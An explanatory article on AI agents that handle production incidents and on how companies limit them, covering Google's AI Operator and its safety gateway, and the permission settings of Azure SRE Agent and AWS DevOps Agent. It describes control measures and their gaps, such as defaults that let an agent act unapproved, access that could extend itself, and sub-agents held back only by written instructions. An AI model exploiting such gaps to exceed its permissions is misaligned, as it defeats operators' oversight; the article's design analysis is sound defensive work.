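# AI agent teams in software operations and how they are overseen

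## Operations work and the agents that now do it

Software operations is the work of keeping software available and correct once it is in use. Operations engineers look after production, the live systems and data that customers depend on, and step in when something fails. Many large companies organize this work as site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google and uses automation and measured reliability targets to run large services. Engineers take turns being on call to answer alerts at any hour. Companies have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, language-model systems that read the alerts, look for the cause and in some cases restart a service or undo a bad release. The work gives agents some power to damage production, so companies have had to decide how much an agent may do without approval and who checks it.

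### One incident, from alert to repair

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on automated operations, uses an invented failure that covers most of what operations staff do. The version here adds a few details. An online shop releases a new version of its payment service, which keeps objects in a cache, a temporary store in memory, with no size limit. At first nobody notices. Over several hours the memory fills, and the program pauses more and more often to look for memory it can free. Payment calls slow down. The checkout service waits too long for an answer and sends its request again. These retries add load to a payment service that already cannot keep up, and customers abandon their orders.

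This is an incident, a period in which a service fails its users or credibly threatens to. Zhao and colleagues divide the response into six stages: detect, triage, localize, diagnose, mitigate and learn. Ordinary monitoring software already handles most detection. It measures how long checkouts take and raises an alert when too many exceed the shop's target time. It raises many alerts, because every service that waits on payment starts to show errors at about the same time. In triage, someone decides that the alerts belong to one incident, judges how serious it is and passes it to the team that owns the payment service.

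Localizing the fault is difficult. Checkout may well have the worst numbers because its own retries increase its traffic, and an engineer who goes by the worst graph will start in the wrong place. Telemetry, the metrics, logs and traces that a running system records about itself, helps the engineer find the right one. A trace follows a single request from service to service, and here the traces show checkout requests waiting for payment. The engineer then has to explain the mechanism. They see that the payment service's memory has climbed steadily since the afternoon's release, read the code change and find a cache with no limit. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted. By that definition, the root cause is the release, and the full memory and the retries are consequences.

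Restarting the payment service empties its memory and speeds up checkout for a few hours, but the faulty version is still running, so the memory fills again. A rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change, removes the cause. Both actions count as mitigation, which means anything that stops the harm, whether or not the cause remains. Even after the rollback, the incident continues until response times are back within target and the service has worked through the backlog of delayed orders. In the learning stage, the team writes up what happened and adds safeguards, such as an alert on memory growth and a test that would have caught the leak before release.

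### The tasks that went first

In IT departments, level 1 support staff handle routine requests and pass what they cannot solve to level 2 specialists. Ivanti, which sells IT-management software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals for *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026). Agents were most common in level 1 support, at 61 percent, with network operations and level 2 support close behind. For engineers who look after production, the comparable routine tasks are grouping alerts, collecting logs, restarting a stuck service and drafting runbooks, the step-by-step guides that staff follow during an incident.

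Volume is one reason agents took over these tasks first. SRE teams call repetitive manual work "toil", and the median respondent to another vendor's survey, LogicMonitor's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), put it at 34 percent of their work. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) quotes an executive at NeuBird, which sells an operations agent, describing customers who received millions of alerts a day while their teams stayed the same size or shrank. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is easy to believe that infrastructure grew and staffing did not.

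The other reason is that mistakes in these tasks are easy to undo. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, a seller of monitoring software. Finding root causes, tuning alerts and drafting runbooks were common jobs for agents. Writing new code was the least common, and about a quarter of respondents never gave it to an agent. A badly set alert takes a minute to fix, but bad code in production can take down the service. Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar order, starting agents on actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically.

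"Lower-level" is a slightly misleading term for some of this work, since finding a root cause can take a room full of senior engineers an hour. Companies could hand that task to agents early because reading telemetry doesn't change the system, so a wrong answer does no damage until somebody acts on it.

### Scripts, assistants and agents

Operations teams were automating their work with scripts long before language models. A script runs the same steps every time, such as restarting the payment service whenever its memory use passes 90 percent. In the invented incident, such a script would restart the service every few hours all night without fixing the memory leak. A chat assistant is more flexible but does less by itself. The engineer pastes in an alert and some error messages, and the assistant suggests a memory leak as the cause. The engineer then decides what to look at next and carries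 out every step.

An operations agent chooses each query or action based on what it has just found. When investigating slow checkouts, it might pull the traces, see that they are waiting for payment, and so request the payment service's memory graph. If memory use starts to climb at 3 p.m., the agent looks up what the company released at that time. If the graph is flat, it checks something else. Birol Yildiz, who runs the German incident-response company iLert, distinguishes agents from workflows in the same way in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*. He calls a program that checks his email every hour and drafts replies a workflow, even if it contains a language model, because someone else set its steps in advance.

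Yildiz also describes a real incident that no script would have covered. An outside security test found a weakness in iLert's status pages, the public web pages where a company shows customers how well its service is running. iLert's engineers fixed the weakness with a network rule, but the rule was too broad and cut the status-page service off from its database, so the metrics on the pages stopped updating. The agent starts with only a report that "metrics" are not working, and iLert runs many services related to metrics. Yildiz says the agent lists the running services whose names might fit, searches their logs, finds one that cannot reach its database, and then checks recent code changes until it finds the network rule.

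The case shows clearly how an agent works, but it is weaker evidence of how well the agent works, because Yildiz gives no time or score for it. iLert wants its agent to finish such an analysis within four minutes and can time it precisely. It has no similarly precise measure of whether the answer was right, because users rarely press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Several agents with different roles, tools or permissions can also share a task as an agent team. iLert has one agent that maps a customer's systems, another that looks for causes and a third that checks fixes. Zhao and colleagues think dividing the work this way is worthwhile when it provides independent evidence or an independent check. Agents that work from the same context can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

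It is hard to say how many companies run agents of this kind, because most of the figures come from vendors. In LogicMonitor's 2026 survey, 18 percent of respondents said their organization had implemented agents, and 38 percent planned to within a year. Ivanti found a much higher share, 57 percent, using agents in at least several important workflows, but it asked about IT work in general, including help desks, and only at employers of 500 people or more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling* (2026) reported in February that the analyst firm Gartner expects 85 percent of enterprises to use AI tools for SRE by 2029, up from less than 5 percent in 2025, but a company could buy such a tool without letting it make changes to systems.

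### Four grades of authority

An agent's authority is what it is allowed to do without a new human decision, not what it is able to do. Four grades of authority are enough to describe most systems.

| Grade | What the agent may do | In the payment incident | Level in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Summarize, explain and recommend, while a person gathers the evidence and acts | Suggests that the new release leaks memory | L1 |
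| Read-only investigation | Choose and run its own queries, but change nothing | Pulls the traces, the memory graph and the release record | L2 |
| Action after approval | Prepare a specific change and make it once a person agrees | Prepares the rollback and waits for the on-call engineer | L3 |
| Bounded autonomous action | Make changes of a kind that people approved in advance | Rolls back the payment service by itself, and may change nothing else | L4 |

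Zhao and colleagues also include an L0, for software that only scores the data someone gives it. Only two of the 22 systems they audited had any authority to change a service. Google has its own five-level scale.

Permission to act depends on what the action could break, whether anyone can reverse it and how anyone would know that it had worked, so better diagnoses alone do not justify moving an agent down this table. Suppose the agent in the payment incident is certain, and right, that the release caused the leak. It may still not know whether, after a rollback, the old version could read the orders that the new version has saved since the afternoon. The rollback would also reopen any security hole that the release had closed. Even a restart wipes the memory whose contents would have shown what was leaking.

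Zhao and colleagues build this separation into their formal definition of an agent. At each step the agent draws a decision *d* from a policy π(*B*, *O*, *G*, *K*, *T*, *P*), where *B* is the current set of candidate causes, *O* is everything the agent has observed so far, *G* is the map of service dependencies, *K* is its stored operational knowledge, *T* is its tools and *P* is its permissions. The decision can be a query, a test, an action, a call for human help or a stop. Any action must belong to *A*, the set of actions currently allowed without a new human decision. New telemetry adds to *O* and may narrow *B* to a single cause, but it cannot relax the limits on *A*.

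A definition alone proves nothing, and a company could write a rule that lets the agent do more whenever it is confident. People would still have decided the agent's authority in advance, but they would have based it on the agent's own estimate of its reliability, which is a poor basis for a limit meant to contain the agent's errors. Authority also doesn't require understanding. The script that restarts the payment service at 90 percent memory has bounded autonomous authority but cannot diagnose anything.

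Withholding authority does harm too, because the shop loses orders while the agent waits for a person. Yildiz says that iLert's more mature customers usually acknowledge an alert within two minutes, and he allows another two for a person woken at night to reach a laptop. So there is a fair case for approving the rollback in advance, provided the company has the safeguards that Zhao and colleagues ask for at this grade: a strict limit on the permitted actions, a trial on a small part of the system first, a check afterwards that the service has recovered, and a switch that turns the agent off. The company can test all of these before an incident.

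How much agents do without human approval varies in practice. iLert demonstrates its agent doing everything from diagnosis to repair, but Yildiz says the company always adds "don't do this at home", and it advises customers to give the agent read-only access. In Ivanti's survey, 47 percent reported AI-driven automation that restarts services on its own, though that description could include some fairly ordinary scripts. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) describes a survey in which 77 percent said their organization hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), another vendor survey, found that 52 percent of its 300 decision-makers were comfortable with AI that fully repairs incidents by itself, which does not mean they would enable it.

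### Three questions about oversight

Most of the oversight problem consists of three questions: what the agent could change, who could stop it in time, and who answered for the result. Knowing the agent's official grade of authority is not always enough to answer them.

An agent's access rights determine what it could change. Suppose the shop tells its agent only to investigate, but runs it under the on-call engineer's own login. The agent could still delete the payment records, and the only safeguard is that it follows a written instruction. A login without write access to the database would prevent the deletion whatever the model did.

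Having a person approve an agent's actions does not guarantee that anyone could stop it in time. The on-call engineer has a few minutes to judge a plausible explanation while customers wait. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the respondents to Splunk's survey had no way to measure whether their agents' diagnoses were right, and only 58 percent said they could reliably catch a model inventing an answer. Checking the agent's reasoning takes time, a burden known as the "verification tax". Engineers who skip the check may approve a fluent but doubtful diagnosis, and Zhao and colleagues suggest watching for very short review times as a sign of this. With bounded autonomous action, no person sees the change beforehand, so the limits set on the agent have to block harmful changes.

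In Splunk's survey, 38 percent of organizations had not decided which team owns a misbehaving agent: the data scientists who built the model, the engineers who run the infrastructure or the security team. Ivanti found that 85 percent of IT professionals said every agent and workflow had a named owner, but only 42 percent said accountability was clear. If a rollback in the payment incident made the evening's orders unreadable, knowing the agent's registered owner would not settle whether the fault lay with the engineer who approved the rollback, the team that set the agent's permissions or the company that sold the agent.

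## Google's AI Operator and the gateway that checks it

Google runs an agent called AI Operator that responds to production alerts before a person does. It works out what has gone wrong and chooses a mitigation, but it cannot make the change itself. It has to submit each change to separate software, which checks it and can refuse it or send it to an engineer. *AI in SRE*, which Google released in May 2026, describes both the agent and the checking software. Its authors, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describe the software as a safety gateway. They also call it Actus, the Actuation Agent and the Mitigation Safety Verification Agent.

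### One alert, step by step

Suppose a service runs at three sites of equal size, and site A starts returning errors. Before the alert reaches the on-call engineer, a system called AI Alert intercepts it and spends about two minutes gathering context. It queries the monitoring systems, logs, recent changes and dependency map in parallel, and looks for similar past incidents. It attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data. AI Alert has read-only access.

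The delay usually makes little difference to the engineer. Swapnil Haria, a software engineer who builds these agents, says in Google's July 2025 podcast *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria* that people typically take three or four minutes to get to their desks after an alert.

AI Operator tests several explanations at once and can start sub-agents to investigate one of them further. For site A, one sub-agent might read the error logs while another checks the services the site depends on. Google guides the agent with examples of how experienced engineers investigated similar incidents. It also keeps the text the model handles at each step as short as possible, because a model can lose track or invent things over a long investigation. The on-call engineer can follow the agent's written reasoning on a shared screen and tell it to look elsewhere.

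Say AI Operator diagnoses a network fault at site A and chooses to drain the site, which means sending its traffic to the other two sites. Draining is one of Google's standard mitigations, along with restarting a service, rolling back a release and adding capacity. Getting teams to use the same names for these actions took some work. Haria says an early version of the list included "escalate", meaning to pass a problem to another service's on-call engineer. Some staff took it to mean raising the incident's severity, so the team changed it to "delegate".

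After the drain, AI Operator waits for a set period and stops if the alert clears. Otherwise, it investigates again and looks for a different mitigation. If it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its safe limits, it hands the incident to an engineer and posts the full history of its investigation so the engineer doesn't have to start again.

A cleared alert is only partial evidence of success because the cause may remain, as it would after a restart in the payment incident. Google accepts this during mitigation, when engineers often don't yet know the cause.

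*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) uses a simulated incident to show what can happen when the first attempt fails. The tool is a different one, an assistant that an engineer runs from a terminal. The assistant recommends restarting a job, the engineer approves, and the restart fails. The assistant then finds that no other job in the same group of machines is failing, which points to the job's own code or configuration. The engineer shows it where the source code is, and in under two minutes it finds an error in a recent configuration change. Because Google staff ran this as a demonstration, it is better evidence of how the tool works than of how often it succeeds.

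### What the gateway checks

Papapanagiotou and colleagues separate the agent that reasons from the software that acts so that Google can change the model without loosening the limits on it. The gateway first gives AI Operator a list of available tools. The agent cannot write its own script and run it on production. When it asks to drain site A, for example, the gateway fills in the details to produce a specific plan.

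The gateway then does a dry run, which predicts the plan's effects without carrying it out. Suppose the three sites have equal capacity and each is running at 60 percent. Draining site A would split its load evenly between B and C, raising each to 90 percent. If the sites had started at 80 percent, B and C would each need 120 percent of their capacity. The gateway must refuse that drain, because it would turn a failure at one site into an overload at the other two.

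If *n* equal sites each run at load *u*, draining one raises the load on each of the others to *nu*/(*n* − 1). With three sites, that exceeds 100 percent when *u* is above two-thirds. The refusal would be right even if AI Operator had diagnosed the fault at site A perfectly, because draining A would overload B and C. An engineer might add capacity first, or move only some of the traffic.

Next, the gateway checks that the action targets an open incident. This should stop an agent from draining a site because of an alert that someone dealt with yesterday. This check is weak on its own, because an open incident shows that something is wrong but not that draining the site would help.

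The gateway also checks for other actions in progress, which the capacity calculation could miss. At 60 percent load, draining either site A or site B alone is safe. But if one agent drained A while another drained B, both dry runs could have shown the action to be safe, and site C would be left with 180 percent of the load it can carry.

The last check before the change is a risk score that takes into account releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget, which is the amount of failure its reliability target allows. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give the example of a rollback that is normally safe but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration. If the score is high, or production is behaving oddly, the gateway withdraws permission to act autonomously and sends the request to an engineer for approval. The drain that leaves B and C at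 90 percent could reasonably require approval, since a rise in traffic of just over 11 percent would overload both.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not explain how Google calculates the score or which failed checks an engineer can override. The gateway is a much weaker safeguard if a tired engineer can approve the 120 percent drain than if it refuses that drain to everyone. The paper's general rule is that no infrastructure tool should be able to take down production on its own, whether a person or an agent is using it, which suggests that the capacity check should apply to engineers too.

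Once the change is under way, the gateway keeps checking whether it has worked. Google also requires rate limits and automatic cut-offs for agents, so that one stuck in a loop cannot repeat an action indefinitely. For wider problems, engineers can use the "Red Button", a set of emergency controls that pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw permission for autonomous action everywhere. If engineers withdrew that permission, agents could still propose changes for approval, which might help in a large outage.

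Someone has to notice the problem before pressing the button, and pausing an action does not reverse it, so traffic that has already left site A stays at B and C. Google's playbooks can include steps for undoing a change, and a research system called STRATUS uses a dedicated agent to undo changes.

### The agent's own account

The gateway can apply different rules to agents and people only if it can tell them apart. Google therefore does not want agents to run under the account of the person using them and inherit that person's permissions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that if an agent has a developer's standing access, one bad prompt could bring down Google's services worldwide.

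Each agent instead has an identity separate from any person's. Google gives an agent access only when needed and only for the task at hand, a rule known as least privilege. The separate identity also lets Google reserve some actions for people. *AI in SRE*, a shorter post by Malesevic and Heiser that introduces the paper, adds that agents must be able to explain what they did and which options they rejected.

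Separate identities also make the records more useful. If AI Operator drained site A under the on-call engineer's account, the drain would be logged as the engineer's action. When the agent has its own account, investigators can trace the drain to it and reconstruct what it did. That doesn't settle who is responsible for a bad drain, and the paper does not address this question for agents that act without approval.

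### Five levels of autonomy

Google describes how much an agent may do with five levels, which fit fairly well with the four grades of authority.

| Google's level | What the software does | What Google requires first | Grade of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | At most raises the alert, and people do the rest | Nothing | None |
| L1, assisted | Investigates and suggests a cause, and a person makes any change | Investigation tools that staff actually use | Advice and read-only investigation |
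| L2, partial | Prepares a change and makes it once a person approves | Confidence in the agent's proposals and a safe way to carry them out | Action after approval |
| L3, high | Acts without approval in well-defined cases | High precision, proven reliability and strong safety controls | Bounded autonomous action |
| L4, full | Plans several steps, watches their effects and changes course until the service is stable | Ability to manage complex incidents from start to finish | Bounded autonomous action, extended to a whole incident |

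The step from L2 to L3 is the most important, because it removes the person who would have seen a bad change before it happened. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require stronger evidence at this step, in proportion to the action's risk. An agent earns L3 for one kind of incident at a time, so permission to restart a stuck job would not let it drain a site.

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, where it needs an engineer's approval, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it can act alone. The paper does not define "minor", but its examples of routine incidents are local capacity shortages and brief task failures of a known kind. *Agents in Action*, the abstract of a DevOpsDays talk about Google's agents, lists similar chores for them to take over: routine capacity alerts, stuck releases and noisy tickets with little impact.

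The line between L3 and L4 is less clear than it looks in the table. Google lists trying another mitigation when the first one fails as an L4 ability, but AI Operator already does this. L4 also includes incidents that no simple playbook covers, and people would find it much harder to decide in advance which actions were safe in those incidents.

Other statements from Google suggest that autonomous action is still rare. In July 2025, Haria said his team's agents had to ask a person before changing anything outside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. In January 2026, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas still had the engineer confirm each change. In Google's May 2026 podcast *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko, who leads SRE at Google, said of mitigation that "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point." He also said that Google allows agents to make only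 a fairly limited range of changes. Malesevic and Heiser wrote the same month that agents mitigate issues autonomously "in some cases".

Zelesko's remark seems to conflict with L3 as the paper describes it, but he was probably speaking about mitigation in general and leaving out a small group of minor incidents. Google has started to let agents act alone, but its head of SRE does not describe this as the normal way to fix production.

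Zelesko expects engineers to be on call much less in the future. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it is counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the scale of the work. Haria, however, worries that engineers will stop learning from outages they never see.

### How Google tests the agent

Google decides whether an agent is ready for more authority partly by comparing its choices with what people did in real incidents. This requires a record of what fixed each incident, but Haria said in Google's 2025 podcast that in 99 percent of cases his team had no idea what the on-call engineer had done. The logs and dashboards that an agent would need to investigate an old incident also disappear, sometimes within 20 or 30 days.

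Google now asks engineers which mitigation they used while they still remember it. When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, software suggests the specific mitigation, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Google calls these human-verified answers Golden data. It also has Bronze data, which software labels using rules of thumb, and Silver data, which software labels to a minimum standard that Google sets by comparison with the Golden data.

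Bad labels can make an agent look better or worse than it is. If the software mislabels 10 of 100 incidents, an agent that made the right choice every time would score 90, while one that made the same mistakes as the software would score 100. Golden data reduces this problem if the engineers check the suggestions carefully. But an engineer who has just spent two hours on an outage may click "accept" without much thought, which makes the software's guess the Golden answer.

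Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades how the agent investigated, and ordinary software grades the mitigation the agent chose. An agent that recommends a rollback gets no credit for its mitigation unless it names the exact program and version.

Google scores the mitigations by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's proposals that were right, and recall is the share of all the correct mitigations that it found. Suppose each of 100 incidents has one correct mitigation, and the agent proposes something in 80 of them and is right in 72. Its precision is 90 percent and its recall is 72 percent. Precision matters more for an agent that acts without approval, because a wrong mitigation may harm production, whereas an incident for which the agent proposes nothing goes to a person.

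These tests measure agreement with engineers, who are not always right. If an engineer restarted a service when a drain would have worked faster, an agent that chose the drain would lose marks. Nobody can rerun the incident to find out who was right. Medrano Llamas says in the podcast that production is not a sandbox, so an operations agent can't try its work safely first, as a coding agent can.

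A good score also doesn't rule out rare mistakes. If an agent got 300 representative test incidents right in a row, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate would still be about 1 percent. Haria mentions 1,000 incidents a day as a rough illustration of Google's scale. At a 1 percent error rate, an agent acting on all of them would make about ten mistakes a day. The gateway helps because it can block a dangerous drain without checking whether the diagnosis behind it was correct.

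### What the figures measure

Google's two main published results are about helping people respond faster. Both use mean time to mitigate, the average time to stop harm to users.

The first result comes from a tool that gives the on-call engineer one likely cause of an incident and suggests how to check it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say Google compared incidents with and without the tool in an A/B test and found that mean time to mitigate was 10 percent lower with it.

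The second is a reduction of roughly 44 percent from investigation dashboards, which gather the relevant graphs, past incidents and playbook instructions on one screen. The dashboards also run automated checks, using more than a hundred troubleshooting tools that product teams built for their own systems. The 44 percent applies only to incidents that the dashboards support. The paper does not describe how the comparison was made, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of incident. For example, teams may have built tools first for the failures they understood best.

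The paper also attributes a 195 percent increase in the dashboards' findings to machine learning, but it does not report how many of the extra findings were useful.

In both cases a person decided what to do, so neither result shows how well AI Operator performs when it acts alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but they don't give an error rate for its autonomous actions or say how many incidents it resolved, how many changes it made without approval or how often the gateway stopped it. They show one run in which it misdiagnosed the cause and failed to fix the problem. A language model then wrote a critique and filed a bug with a plan to improve the agent.

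All of these figures come from Google. The company has not published an error rate, though it probably could, because it stores a record of every AI Operator run. Without one, there is a good case for the gateway's design but little public evidence of how safe the whole system is in use.

### Too many changes to review or undo

Google wants agents to handle more incidents because it expects agents to write much more code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues plan for up to four times as many code changes and want to keep the cost of operations steady. Google has not reported reaching this fourfold target. There is some evidence that faster development makes software less reliable. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute* reports that a 2025 Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals linked AI use with faster delivery and less stable software. The survey did not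 show that AI caused the instability.

Many companies have an engineer read each change line by line before release. An engineer who reviews five changes a day, at half an hour each, spends two and a half hours on them. Four times as many changes would take ten hours, so people would probably approve changes they had barely read. Some changes are also too large for any single reviewer to grasp fully. In an account published by Google Cloud, a member of Google's Office of the CTO describes producing one while working with an AI agent.

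Papapanagiotou and colleagues want people to review the design before an agent writes the code. For the payment service, an engineer might approve a specification that limits the cache's memory. A separate agent would then write the tests, because Google wants to isolate the agent that writes the code from the agents that test or review it. An agent that forgot to limit the cache would probably also forget to test for a limit. The separation is sensible, but two agents built on the same model could still miss the same problems. It also won't help much if the specification leaves out memory and the engineer doesn't raise it.

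Rootly, which sells incident-management software, has changed its review rules for a similar reason. According to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026), the company no longer requires engineers to keep each change small, now that agents write most of its code. Instead, it considers how much of the system a change could damage (its blast radius) and whether engineers can switch the change off or roll it back.

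Rollback gets harder as changes become more frequent. Suppose a team releases five changes an hour and takes four hours to notice that one was faulty. By then it has released about 20 more, and going back to the version before the fault would remove them all, perhaps including a security fix. At four times that rate, it would remove about 80, and the team would have to find the fault within an hour to keep the number at 20. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed code change).

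Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first and wait to see whether anything breaks, but long waits would hold up the extra changes. Google therefore wants automated checks that judge the health of each release faster and adjust the pace of the rollout accordingly.

It also wants engineers to rely more on feature flags, settings that turn one part of a program on or off without a new release. If the payment team had put its new cache behind a flag, it could have turned off the cache and kept every later change. Somebody has to add the flag beforehand, though, and make sure the service still works with the feature off.

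If there is no flag, Google proposes to fix forward, meaning AI writes a small patch and the team releases it on top of the newer changes. This keeps the security fix but puts new code into production during an incident, when there is least time to check it.

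## Commercial operations agents and the permissions they come with

Google built AI Operator and its gateway for its own engineers. Most other companies buy an agent and then have to decide what it may change. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, named after its Azure cloud, and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells AWS DevOps Agent. (DevOps is the practice of having the same team write software and run it.) The agents investigate incidents in much the same way, but they differ in how easily they can change production and in what their default settings allow.

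### Two agents and their settings

When AWS (2026) put its agent on general release in March, it said the agent would investigate incidents, help prevent new ones and handle requests from operations staff. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a firewall blocks traffic an application needs. AWS's monitoring service raises an alarm, and a small program passes the details to the agent. The agent reads the firewall's logs and rules, the network routes and recent configuration changes. If someone has blocked a website the application needs, the agent identifies that change as the cause and writes a mitigation plan for a person to review. The agent also does some work before software is released, such as reviewing code changes and testing websites.

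Microsoft's agent responds to incidents by following plans the customer sets up. It also runs scheduled tasks, such as daily health checks and cost reports. In an example from Microsoft, the agent finds that an application is slow because it is short of memory, proposes a restart and warns that this may cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime.

| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can it change production? | Yes, within the access the customer gives it | Yes, since August 2026, if the customer turns this on |
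| Default setting | Asks first in general, but acts alone on incident plans and scheduled tasks | Read-only |
| Whose identity it uses | Its own, or briefly an administrator's | Roles that the customer sets up for it |
| How a person approves | An administrator presses "Approve" or "Deny" | The agent pauses until an operator approves or rejects the change |
| What the record shows | Who lent the agent extra permissions | Which operator approved each change |
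| How sub-agents get roles | The customer writes instructions and chooses tools | The customer writes custom agents, which can pass work to sub-agents with the same tools |

### Microsoft's two defaults

In the July 2025 preview, Microsoft required the user's approval for any action the agent took. Customers can now choose between Review mode, in which the agent proposes a change and waits for approval, and Autonomous mode, in which it makes the change and reports it afterwards. These modes correspond to action after approval and bounded autonomous action.

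Microsoft's document gives Review as the default for the agent as a whole, but Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. Suppose the online shop leaves its agent in Review and adds a plan for payment alerts without changing the plan's own setting. Based on Microsoft's table, the agent could then roll back the payment service at night without asking anyone.

Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a customer following this advice has to check the setting on every plan. It also suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds that staff consistently approve. That trial is short for a team with few incidents. Even if the agent got 20 representative proposals right in a row, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate would be about 14 percent.

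In review mode, the approval buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post in Teams or query outside data without approval, unless the customer adds separate rules for those tools. During the payment incident, it could email staff a wrong diagnosis while waiting for permission to restart anything.

The agent's access rights set a second limit, which Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains. Each agent has its own account, called a managed identity, which has no permissions until the customer assigns it systems. The customer chooses between Reader access, for investigation, and Privileged access, which lets the agent make changes directly.

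Reader includes permission to acknowledge and close alerts and to update monitoring settings across the customer's whole Azure subscription, so it is not quite read-only. An agent that wrongly closed the payment alert could prolong the incident without changing the payment service.

Microsoft says its agent can run any Azure command that the agent's identity permits, and one of its examples is a command that grants access rights. A customer who let the agent grant access might find it hard to say what it could change, because it could extend its own access or someone else's.

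If the agent lacks permission for a change, it can ask an administrator to lend theirs for that one operation. It does this even in Autonomous mode, so an agent with Reader access still has to ask before restarting a service. After the operation, the agent returns to its own identity and the result shows the administrator's name, according to Microsoft. This brief form of inherited permissions is safer than running the agent under an engineer's login all day. The administrator still needs to read the request carefully, because their account may have much wider access than the agent's.

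### Amazon's approval for each change

Until August 2026, the AWS agent could investigate a fault and write a plan, but a person had to carry it out. According to *What's new*, the product's change log, AWS added "directed actions" on August 25. These are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available from the start, but the customer has to turn on those that create or modify anything.

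Three days later, Takayama (2026) published a test of the feature, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, on Classmethod's developer blog. The customer first gives the agent a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that software can take on temporarily. AWS's ready-made role excludes little besides identity and account management, but the role only sets the maximum permissions. When an operator approves a change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the systems it affects.

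A change can go ahead only if the customer's role permits it, AWS lists it as a supported action, and an operator approves it. AWS blocks some operations even if an operator approves them. The agent can't delete servers, databases or other resources, so people must do that with their own credentials. It can't change its own permission limits. It also can't start a server or program that has its own role, because the agent could then use it to do things the agent's own credentials forbid.

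Takayama tried two faults from an AWS demonstration. In one, the test removed a firewall rule, which cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and wrote a plan that included adding a rule, but it could not add the rule because AWS's list of supported actions did not include that step. In the other, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route. The application then recovered.

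The refusal shows that strict limits can delay a fix. In a real outage, someone would have had to add the rule by hand while customers waited. The limits also cover less than those of Google's gateway. AWS checks whether the agent may perform an operation, but Takayama describes nothing like Google's dry run, so the operator has to predict a change's effects before approving it.

For investigations, AWS advises customers to grant only the read-only permissions the agent needs. AWS runs the agent's own code in a separate, isolated environment for each investigation, and the code cannot modify or delete the customer's resources from there. Read-only access still carries some risk. Since August 5, customers can let the agent decrypt protected data, which might help it find a fault but could also expose customers' records.

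The agent pauses when it needs approval, and the operator's answer is "APPROVED" or "REJECTED", according to AWS's *ApprovalAction* reference page. CloudTrail, AWS's account activity log, links each approval and action to the operator who gave the approval. AWS warns customers not to put passwords in unexpected parts of a request, because CloudTrail would store them as written.

### What a sub-agent's role controls

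Customers of both products can set up additional agents for particular jobs. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog shows how to create a sub-agent for Atlassian's products, which many companies use to track work and manage incidents. The customer writes instructions for the sub-agent, connects it to Atlassian and can list other agents it may hand work to. The sample instructions tell it to confirm the project with the user before creating anything.

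The connection gives the sub-agent every tool on Atlassian's server, including tools for closing alerts and deleting entries from the company's list of services. Microsoft recommends connecting it with a personal access token, which carries the permissions of the person who created it. Microsoft's suggested link selects all the permissions for that server, though the customer can choose fewer. A sub-agent meant to look up tickets might therefore be able to delete records, with only its written instructions to prevent this.

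AWS offers ready-made agents for jobs such as release testing, and customers can write custom ones that run on a schedule or when an event occurs. Each custom agent can read and write only the knowledge stores that the customer attaches to it. If an agent nears the limit of its context window, it automatically passes work to a sub-agent with the same tools and skills. This helps with long investigations but doesn't provide the independent check that Zhao and colleagues want from an agent team.

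### New identities in November and December

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft gave Azure SRE Agent its own identity in Entra, the system companies use to manage staff accounts, and let it join Teams as a member. It also released a preview in which the agent can investigate systems in AWS and Google Cloud. In AWS's logs, the agent's sessions have the same name in every investigation, so an auditor could see that the agent had read a database but would need other details, such as the time, to work out why.

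A debugging tool that Microsoft previewed at the same event works under the developer's own account instead of a separate identity. It is read-only and asks the developer before it looks at any data, so inherited permissions do less harm than they would in an agent that can make changes.

Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot is an agent for ordinary office work. According to *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, it began to reach customers in Microsoft's Frontier program on November 17. It has its own identity, memory and tools, follows up on recurring work and asks a person to review important actions.

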